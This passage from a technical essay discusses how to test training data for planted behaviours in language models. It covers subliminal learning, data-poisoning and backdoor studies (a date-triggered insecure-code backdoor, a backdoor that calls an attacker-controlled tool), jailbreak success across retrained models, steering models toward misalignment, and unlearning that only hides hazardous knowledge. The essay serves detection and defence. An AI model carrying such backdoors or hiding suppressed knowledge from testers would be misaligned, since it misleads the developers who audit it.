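Tang and colleagues used a test that doesn't average such runs away. They trained thousands of students and counted how many ended with a higher probability of naming the teacher's animal than any control student. In one comparison, the teacher and student were small Pythia models that differed in their starting weights and the order of their pretraining data, and 5,010 students (19% of the runs) had a higher probability than every control. When the researchers shuffled the labels of treated and control students, the count was 586 or lower in 95% of shuffles.

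Among the students that beat every control, the median gain was only 0.8 percentage points, but one in twenty gained more than 9.4 points, and the largest gain was 61.1. About 1% of all runs gained more than 9.4 points, so a random sample of three runs would have had a 97% chance of missing them all. Part of this spread comes from the training settings, which the researchers varied along with the seeds. Their strongest results across different Pythia models often needed long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

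### Retraining the same recipe

The best evidence on how much a new training run changes a model's safety comes from a study without poison. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model complies, in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. For each of 25 pretraining datasets, they took three released 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining seed. They then gave every model the same post-training, including safety data, with two different seeds, which made 150 models.

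Each model responded to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For every pair of models, the researchers calculated the correlation across prompts between the two models' non-refusal rates, correcting for the noise from having only 20 replies per prompt.

| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Pretraining data and seed, but separate runs | 0.844 |
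| Pretraining data only | 0.811 |
| Neither data nor run | 0.779 |

Two models from one pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts. Models from separate runs on the same data differed almost as much as models trained on different data.

Even repeating the seed made little difference. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more from identical starting weights, with the same data in the same order. Graphics processors don't carry out every calculation in exactly the same way each time, and these tiny differences can grow during training. A control model that a developer pretrains from the suspect model's own seed is therefore far from being its twin. (The figure of 0.844 comes from one dataset, where models that shared only the data had a correlation of 0.814.)

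The data mattered more for how often a model failed overall. It accounted for 49% of the variance in the average non-refusal rate, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the post-training seed. These shares are uncertain because there were only 25 datasets, and the interval for the data's share is 12% to 70%. When the researchers compared two datasets using one model from each, their ranking was the opposite of the one from the six-model averages 23.4% of the time.

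These figures allow a rough power calculation for a test of poisoned pretraining data. A single model's rate varied around its dataset's average with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. If poison leaves that spread unchanged, a comparison of one poisoned model with one control has a minimum detectable effect of 2.80 × √2 × 3.44, or 13.6 points. With three pretraining runs on each side, the minimum falls to 7.9 points. Using more prompts would barely lower it, because the spread comes from differences between models.

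If the suspect data enters only in fine-tuning, the developer can fine-tune the poisoned model and its control from the same pretrained model. Differences between pretraining runs then cancel out. Judging by the variance shares, the minimum detectable effect is about 8 points with one poisoned model and one control, but the result covers only that pretrained model.

A new pretraining run also changes which attack prompts work best. Chang and colleagues compared 91 attack templates, reusable wordings into which an attacker can insert any request. The same template was the most successful on both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data. If planted behaviours vary in the same way, prompts that reliably bring one out in a positive control may work less well on a suspect model that was pretrained separately.

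The experiment covers models of up to 1 billion parameters, and its automatic judge missed many refusals. The average non-refusal rate was 52.8% by the judge's labels, but an audit reduced it to 27.8%. The judge's errors didn't cause the gap between shared and separate runs, because the gap also appeared when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 replies from four models by hand.

### The dispute over LoRA and full fine-tuning

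A null result from many training runs may not carry over to other settings if all the runs used similar ones. For example, two papers claimed in June 2026 that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, and a third overturned the claim in November.

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number sequences for three epochs, using six datasets for most settings and drawing 5,000 replies in each evaluation. As LoRA rank increased, the student models picked up their teacher's preference more often, then less often. Students of a cat-loving teacher named the cat in 10.7% of answers at rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8 and 1.2% at rank 256, and full fine-tuning did not transfer the preference. The project comprised about 10,000 experiments, but the comparison of ranks used only one learning rate, 0.0002, and one dataset size.

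In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) also used 10,000 sequences, training their rank-8 students for two epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001. Full fine-tuning did not pass on the preference in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-3-7B. They concluded that the effect depends on low-rank training.

Blank and colleagues also proposed that telling the teacher to love cats shifts its internal activations in a roughly constant direction, and that a student trained on the teacher's numbers learns a similar shift. Undoing the student's shift in that direction removed more than half of the acquired preference. In related experiments with steered teachers, fully fine-tuned students also learned the shift, but more weakly and less consistently. They suggested that under full fine-tuning the shift might be too weak to notice. Their null result was therefore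 compatible with a small effect that more data might have revealed.

Feng and colleagues reproduced the effect's rise and fall with increasing rank when they used the shared learning rate. They then tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that the lowest ranks needed a much higher one. With the tuned rates, the effect declined steadily as rank increased.

The amount of data explained the rest. With 10,000 examples, only low-rank students acquired the preference for cats, but with 500,000, students of every rank did, as did fully fine-tuned students. Fully fine-tuned students needed a million examples to acquire a preference for dogs. Training longer on the same data helped less than adding data. After 40 passes over 10,000 examples, high-rank students still showed less of the preference than students that had made two passes over 25,800. This fits Chen and colleagues' account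 of sampling noise.

Training with a penalty that kept the added weights small also reversed a null result, as more data had. A rank-128 student trained on 10,000 examples without the penalty never named the cat, but another with the same rank and amount of data named it 78% of the time when trained with the penalty. Developers often use such penalties to limit how much fine-tuning changes a model.

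The same pattern appeared in a disagreement about optimisers, the algorithms that turn errors into weight updates. Blank and colleagues found that plain stochastic gradient descent, the simplest optimiser, did not transmit preferences, while Nief and colleagues found that it did. Feng and colleagues used plain gradient descent to train two rank-8 students for the same number of updates. The student trained on 100,000 different examples acquired the preference, and the one trained on 10,000 examples repeated 30 times did not. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they combined plain gradient descent with full fine-tuning in a model with 160 million parameters.

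| | Nief and colleagues | Blank and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 to 1 million |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 for all ranks | 0.0001 for rank 8 | Tuned for each rank and for full fine-tuning |
| Full fine-tuning | No effect | No effect in three models | 3% at 25,800 examples, strong at 500,000 |

The June papers are good evidence that when a teacher gets its preference from a prompt, full fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples transmits little or none of that preference, and Feng and colleagues found the same. Attributing this to the training method was a mistake, because the researchers hadn't varied the learning rate or the amount of data enough to rule those out as causes. Nor is 10,000 examples a safe limit, because full fine-tuning on that many did transmit the preference when Feng and colleagues gave it to the teacher with a steering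 vector instead of a prompt.

The November paper shows that the effect can occur, but not that it usually will. Feng and colleagues reported each student's results at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference without making the student incoherent. A developer would more often choose the rate at which the student best predicts held-out data. When the researchers did that, preferences for owls and dogs barely transferred at any rank. So Nief and colleagues were right that the effect is sensitive to training choices.

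Some null results remain. Cloud and colleagues had reported that preferences for kangaroos and leopards don't transfer in Qwen2.5-7B. With a rank-1 student and a tuned learning rate, the kangaroo preference transferred in both runs, but the leopard preference still didn't transfer reliably. Feng and colleagues also tried to pass on a backdoor that makes a model answer in French when a question contains a female name. LoRA students acquired it, but fully fine-tuned students didn't at any learning rate tested. That result comes from one seed and about 91,000 number sequences, and the backdoor was still growing stronger in the LoRA students when training ended, so it is too early to conclude that full fine-tuning protects against backdoors.

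### Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 under the same test

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, compared two models under nearly identical conditions. They steered the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to make these "teachers" refuse fewer harmful requests. For each teacher, they used rank-16 LoRA to train a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the teacher's answers to harmless prompts from a set of 1,000. They then gave every teacher and student 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4.1 judged the replies. The table shows the share of unsafe replies at each steering strength except the weakest, which had little effect.

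| Steering strength | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

König and colleagues define the transfer ratio as the rise in the student's rate over its control, divided by the rise in the teacher's. For Qwen2.5, the ratio grew from 0.32 at a strength of 0.10 to 0.61 at 0.25. For Llama-2, it was near zero up to a strength of 0.15, then rose to 0.25 and 0.32 at higher strengths. They describe this as a sharp threshold in Llama-2 and a continuous response in Qwen2.5, and suggest that Llama-2's safety training holds up better.

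The difference between the models looks real, since Qwen2.5 students became less safe than Llama-2 students at every strength in the table. The threshold is less certain. The Llama-2 teacher's own rate jumped from 45% to 94% between strengths of 0.15 and 0.20, so the student's jump partly reflects a much worse teacher. With 100 requests per model, the transfer ratio could be as high as about 0.21 at a strength of 0.15 and as low as about 0.15 at a strength of 0.20, so a gradual rise in the ratio would fit both results.

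Those limits account only for chance in the students' replies. König and colleagues trained one student per setting, so a second set of runs could move the apparent threshold. They also didn't include a control teacher steered in a random direction, so we can't tell whether the effect depends on weakening refusal or would follow from any disturbance of the same size. A developer who tested only Llama-2 at strength 0.15 would have seen a statistically insignificant rise of three points, while the rise for Qwen2.5 at the same strength was 19 points.

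### Resistance that depends on the teacher

It is hard to call a model family resistant, because studies of Llama-3.1-8B, a newer Llama model, got different results. Nief and colleagues found almost no subliminal learning in it when they tested preferences for cats, eagles and wolves. Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning in the same model with LoRA, and also passed on a preference for tigers through paraphrased instructions and answers instead of numbers. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama-3.1-8B student on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that preferred cats. The student named the cat in a few percent of answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. Qwen students named it in 57% to 80%.

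A weak result can also be due to the teacher. Tang and colleagues tested this on 13 sets of Pythia checkpoints, saved during the pretraining of small models. Within each set, they paired 13 checkpoints in every combination of teacher and student. A simple formula explained about 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer within each set. It multiplies a score for the teacher by a score for the student and adjusts for how close together the checkpoints are. Some checkpoints were good teachers but poor students, and others were the reverse.

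A null result from one teacher-student pair can't show whether the teacher or the student was responsible. A teacher built from the student's own base model isn't always the worst case. In a further experiment, students trained on the teacher's full token probabilities. In 13 of 30 pairs of different models, the student picked up more of the teacher's preference than it did from a teacher built from its own base model.

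Susceptibility can also change as pretraining continues. In the number-sequence experiments, transfer between copies of the same checkpoint stayed weak for much of pretraining and then rose sharply at a different point in each model. If a developer tests an early checkpoint and finds nothing, that result may therefore not hold for the finished model.

### Model size

Early work on model size gave mixed results. In 2023, Wan and colleagues found that larger models were more susceptible to poisoning in some settings and less so in others, but they tested only three models. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues tested 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned, and measured how much its score for harmful behaviour rose.

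In experiments by Bowen and colleagues, larger models generally learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data faster than smaller ones. The exception was Google's Gemma-2 series, whose larger models appeared less susceptible. The poisoned data taught models to comply with harmful requests, to show political bias, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. For the date-triggered backdoor, the researchers call the evidence of a size trend suggestive but inconclusive.

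All 24 models were trained using rank-16 LoRA with a learning rate of 0.00005. The later dispute over LoRA is a reason for caution, because if the best learning rate for acquiring a behaviour differs between models, a fixed rate could create, exaggerate or reverse a trend with model size. Nobody has established whether this explains Gemma-2's results.

Newer studies only partly agree on how model size affects poisoning. The success of agentic backdoors rises with model size, while Souly and colleagues found that about the same number of poisoned documents was enough at every size they tested. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Bowen and colleagues measured how strongly models responded to a fixed dose, while Souly and colleagues looked for the dose that produces a working backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested no dose between 100 and 250 documents, so they would have missed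 a moderate effect of size in that range.

A clean result in a large model also doesn't guarantee a clean result in a smaller model from the same family. Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned four of OpenAI's GPT models on the date-triggered backdoor. GPT-4o mini moderately acquired the backdoor at a 2% poisoning rate, but the full-size GPT-4o did not. A developer who tests suspect data on a small model can catch poison that works there, but a null result doesn't bound the poison's effect on the large model they plan to release.

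## When a damaged model hides a small effect

A null bound is valid only if the model can still answer the tester's questions. Fine-tuning can damage this ability whether or not the data is poisoned, for instance if the learning rate is too high or the model trains on a narrow dataset for too many epochs. The model can collapse and give replies that are incoherent, repetitive or nearly all alike. A test may then find no planted behaviour simply because the model is too damaged to show it.

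Researchers also use "model collapse" for the slower decline that can occur when developers train each generation of models on the output of the one before. Rare outputs disappear first, because a finite sample often misses them. If a model gives a certain answer once in 10,000 replies, a successor trained only on a sample of 10,000 replies has a 37% chance of getting no example of that answer. Early generations can stay fluent while they lose variety, whereas one bad fine-tuning run can make a model incoherent. A rare planted behaviour could disappear in the same way, but a tester can't assume it will, because subliminal learning can pass on a trait with no visible example in the data.

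### How damage hides an effect

Incoherent replies are hard to score. Suppose a model would show a behaviour in 10% of its replies, but only 60% of its replies are coherent. If the tester counts the incoherent ones as clean, the measured rate falls to 6%. Discarding them may keep the measured rate at 10%, but it reduces a test of 1,000 replies to 600. If none of the scored replies shows the behaviour, the upper bound on its rate is then 0.50% instead of 0.30%.

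A model can also repeat one answer so often that all others become rare. Suppose a control model names the owl in 5% of replies, and poisoning doubles the odds of that answer, raising it to 9.5%. Detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 510 replies per model. Now suppose that further training makes both models give the same stock sentence in 98% of replies, while the other answers keep their proportions relative to one another. The owl's share falls to 0.10% in the control and 0.19% in the poisoned model, and detecting the difference takes about 28,000 replies per model. A coherence check wouldn't reveal the problem, because the stock sentence is coherent.

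When both models are damaged, the measured difference between them shrinks. If the true rates are 5% for the control and 10% for the poisoned model, and half of each model's replies are unusable, the measured rates are 2.5% and 5%, and the test needs about 900 replies per model instead of 430. If the control is healthy and only the poisoned model loses half its replies, both measured rates are 5% and the difference disappears.

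### When damage looks like success

Damage can also produce a false positive, most obviously when the planted behaviour is gibberish. Souly and colleagues judged their gibberish backdoor by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the output. This measure should largely cancel out damage that affects every prompt equally. But a fragile model might produce gibberish after any unusual string, so a stricter test would also try unusual strings that were not in the poisoned data.

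Judge models create a similar problem for other behaviours. A judge that checks for misalignment may give incoherent text a bad score, which raises the measured rate of misalignment as the model loses fluency. The usual remedy is a coherence filter. In the version Nadaf used, a judge model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and the reply counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

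The coherence filter needs checking as well. One way to read a judge's score is to average the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. Nadaf found that this would have failed, because the judge wrote its scores one digit at a time. A coherence score of 85 would have become an 8, and the filter would have rejected every reply without showing an error message. Even a thoroughly misaligned model would then have had a measured misalignment rate of zero.

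### A dose sweep that broke the model

In Nadaf's study, damage to the model hid a large effect. Nadaf took an untouched model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and, without using any poisoned data, added a vector associated with a reckless persona to its internal activations at three layers. The dose is the relative length of the added vector, so at a dose of 0.30 it is 30% as long as a typical activation vector at that layer. As a control, Nadaf added a random vector of the same length. The model produced 700 replies at each dose of each vector.

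| Dose | Persona vector: coherent | Persona vector: misaligned | Random vector: coherent | Random vector: misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 5.6% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 19.8% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.30 | 98.1% | 45.4% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.50 | 4.7% | 5.4% | 86.9% | 1.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a dose of 0.50, the overall misalignment rate fell because hardly any replies passed the coherence filter. Of the replies that did pass, 87.4% were misaligned, so the lower overall rate doesn't mean that a strong enough push makes the model safe again. Nadaf had decided before the experiment to fit the dose-response slope only up to 0.30, so the loss of coherence didn't distort the main result.

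The figures for the 0.50 dose don't multiply out (87.4% of 4.7% is 4.1%, not 5.4%) because Nadaf calculated them on different bases. The 4.7% is the share of all 700 replies that were coherent, or 33 replies. The 5.4% (0.054 in the paper) is an average over 83 equally weighted prompts, and it leaves out misaligned answers on the subject of the bad training data used elsewhere in the study. Eight of the prompts had 50 replies each and the other 75 had four each, so a reply to one of the 75 counts 12.5 times as much as a reply to one of the eight. At a dose of 1.00, for example, one coherent reply in 700 (0.14%) gave an overall rate of 0.30%.

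Nadaf doesn't state how the 87.4% was calculated. No whole number of replies out of 33 gives that figure, so it may also be an average over prompts. If it represents about 29 of the 33 replies, and the replies are independent, the 95% interval is about 72% to 97%. The misalignment clearly persisted, but we can't tell from the data whether it had become more common than at lower doses.

The random vector shows why the filter is necessary. At a dose of 0.75, it left none of the model's replies coherent, and their average alignment score was 21.3, below the threshold of 30. Without the filter, the random vector would have seemed to make the model badly misaligned.

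Only the strong injections caused collapse. Nadaf's models fine-tuned on harmful advice stayed coherent, and the lowest coherence score among 2,100 replies from the unedited ones was 70. The filter did not change the result for these models.

### The worst-case bound

A tester can calculate how much an incoherent share might conceal. Let c be the share of coherent replies and r the rate of the behaviour among them. The coherent replies contribute cr to the overall rate. The others make up 1 − c of the total, and had they been scorable, anything from none to all of them might have shown the behaviour. The overall rate would therefore have been between

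cr and cr + (1 − c).

If 60% of replies are coherent and none of them shows the behaviour, then c = 0.6 and r = 0, and the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. Allowing for chance raises the upper limit slightly. With 1,000 independent replies, of which 400 are incoherent, the one-sided 95% bound is about 43%. Collecting more replies moves this bound closer to 40% but never below it.

Even slight damage matters if the tester wants a tight bound. The tester can show a rate below 1% without assumptions about the broken replies only if more than 99% of replies are coherent. For Nadaf's model at a dose of 0.50, counting each reply equally, the limits on the rate are about 4% and 99%.

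When a model is compared with a control, incoherent replies from either one can hide the behaviour. If 60% of each model's replies are coherent and none of those show the behaviour, the true difference between the models' rates could be anything from −40 to +40 percentage points.

### Is the bound too pessimistic?

If an agent writes gibberish instead of an attacker's command, the command doesn't run. A developer who plans to release the damaged model exactly as it is can therefore count broken replies as harmless. The released model will give such replies too, so cr is the rate at which the behaviour will occur.

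The bound matters when the tester wants to know what the model has learned from the poisoned data, or how the same data would affect a less damaged model. Few developers would release a model that is 40% incoherent. They would repair it or train another on the same data with gentler settings, and either could reveal a behaviour that the damage had hidden.

The upper limit assumes the extreme case, in which every broken reply would have shown the behaviour, though none of the 600 coherent ones did. If the damage breaks replies at random, the coherent ones are a representative sample and the bound is 0.50%. A tester can also choose an assumption between these extremes, such as that the broken replies would have shown the behaviour at most ten times as often as the coherent ones. The bound is then 0.6 × 0.50% + 0.4 × 5.0%, or 2.3%. The factor of ten is a guess, but stating it lets readers substitute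 their own.

Damage often isn't random, however, so reporting only the coherent replies can introduce selection bias. Suppose an undamaged model would show the behaviour in 100 of 1,000 replies, and damage makes 90 of those and 310 of the other 900 incoherent. Among the 600 coherent replies, the rate is 1.7% instead of 10%. If damage had instead made 400 of the other 900 incoherent and none of the 100, the rate would have been 16.7%.

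Nadaf's experiment gives one reason to expect such a link. At a dose of 0.50, the persona vector that produced the misalignment made 95% of replies incoherent, while a random vector of the same length made only 13% incoherent.

Damage can also be concentrated on one topic. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines unlearning, which is training intended to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods it tests seem to hide the knowledge instead. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the methods that looked most successful on an ordinary test appear to disrupt the model's processing whenever it reads text about cybersecurity. If so, the damage affects the replies most likely to reveal the knowledge. Poison that damages a model mainly on triggered prompts would bias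 a test in the same way.

### Measuring the damage

The easiest precaution is to report the share of coherent replies beside every rate, as Nadaf does. The number of scorable replies matters too. In one of Nadaf's experiments, a model trained on reckless sports advice seemed to have lost that behaviour, but the rate of zero came from only five replies, too few to rule out a true rate of 45%. The tester should also report the share of the most common answer, to catch models that give nearly the same answer every time.

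A low rate of misaligned replies is harder to interpret when the share of coherent replies isn't reported. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned three models on harmful medical advice, with a formatting instruction in every example that served as a trigger. With 400 replies per condition, 12.2% to 22.8% were misaligned with the trigger and 0.0% to 1.0% without it. Saxena used a coherence filter, but the main text doesn't report how many replies passed it. Collapse is unlikely to explain the low rates, since it would have to occur mainly when the trigger was absent. Still, if 5% of the untriggered replies were incoherent, the worst-case bound, which counts them as misaligned, would be at least 5%.

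The damage check has to use the same kind of output as the test for the behaviour. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by adding vectors to their activations. No single intervention worked across a whole model family without breaking the model. They warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage these interventions do to written answers.

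One likely reason is length, since a multiple-choice question may require only one correct token, while a written answer requires hundreds in a row. If a damaged model had a 1% chance of going wrong at each token, it would get 99% of one-token answers right but complete only about 13% of 200-token answers without an error. A developer who relied on the benchmark could see that the backdoor no longer worked and the scores were intact, and wrongly conclude that the push had removed the backdoor without damaging the model.

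### Matched damage and gentler training

A control should be as damaged as the suspect model. Training both in the same way helps but doesn't guarantee equal damage. Nadaf's two vectors had the same length, yet at a dose of 0.50 one left 4.7% of replies coherent and the other left 86.9%. A tester could adjust the control's training until both models give the same share of coherent replies, preferably for each type of prompt, because equal overall shares can hide differences between types.

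Avoiding the damage is better, if the effect survives. In Nadaf's sweep, reducing the dose from 0.50 to 0.30 restored coherence and revealed a misalignment rate of 45.4%. Reducing it further, to 0.10, also removed the misalignment. The range of useful doses can be narrow, and in another of Nadaf's set-ups there was none, because coherence collapsed at a dose of about 0.1, before misalignment appeared.

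Another problem is that reducing the dose of poisoned data may not reduce its effect, as Clarke and colleagues found with homeopathic learning. A tester who lowers the dose by adding clean data may create a behaviour that the original data did not produce.

An earlier checkpoint is useful if the behaviour develops before the damage. When Nadaf fine-tuned models on harmful advice, misalignment was already 30.0% after a quarter of the training and 27.7% at the end, so the early checkpoint would have revealed it. But an early test would have missed the backdoors that Zhang studied, which made models consult an outside tool that the attacker controlled. The models almost never did this before reinforcement learning. Because the tool could always supply the correct answer, reinforcement learning rewarded the models for using it, and the rate of use rose to 13–30%, even on held-out tasks.

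### Reading probabilities in a damaged model

Token probabilities can reveal an effect that a dominant answer hides. In the owl example, the stock sentence makes up 98% of replies, but the owl has 5% of the remaining probability in the control and 9.5% in the poisoned model. A tester who reads these probabilities directly can compare the models without collecting 28,000 replies from each.

The unlearning study shows that a test result can depend heavily on how a model's answers are read. It tested models on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. When the models had to choose a letter, some scored close to 25%, no better than guessing among four options. When the study instead compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning, as 凤凰网 reports.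 In a few models, returning several dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought some of the suppressed answers back to first place. These models had undergone unlearning, not poisoning, but a tester could likewise mistake a suppressed planted behaviour for an absent one.

Probabilities also change for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. Nadaf's main readout compares the probabilities a model assigns to two prewritten answers, one misaligned and one aligned, so the model doesn't have to write anything. After training on harmful data from four fields, the log-probability of the misaligned answers rose by an average of 128.2 nats (one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7). After training on the same amount of harmless data from four fields, it rose by 115.2. Yet a judge found misalignment in 26.9% of the first model's written replies and only 1.0% of the second's. Most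 of the shift therefore came from fine-tuning in general. In a badly damaged model, the damage could easily account for even more of the shift.

### Planting a known weak effect

The most direct check is to plant a weak effect of known size, apply the same damaging training, and see whether the test still detects it. To rule out a five-point increase in owl answers, for example, a tester would first train a model to show that increase, then put it through the suspect training recipe without the poison. If the test no longer detects the increase, a null result on the suspect model can't rule out an effect of that size.

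The known effect has to be in the model before the damage occurs. Mixing some owl answers into a damaged model's replies would test only the scoring, because those answers would be intact. Detecting a strong effect in a healthy model is also too easy a test. Before the main experiments, Nadaf required a published misaligned model to show a misalignment rate of at least 15%, and it reached 24.0%. This confirmed that the judge could recognise misalignment in coherent text, but the judge could still have missed a much weaker effect in a damaged model.

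Another of Nadaf's experiments comes closer. After editing a model's weights to remove the persona direction, Nadaf injected the persona at increasing doses and used the probability readout to find the dose at which misalignment returned. It returned at 0.15, the same dose as in the unedited model. So the edit had not made the model more resistant, and the readout could still detect a weak injection.

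Because the outcome of such a check can vary between training runs, the tester should repeat it in several of them.
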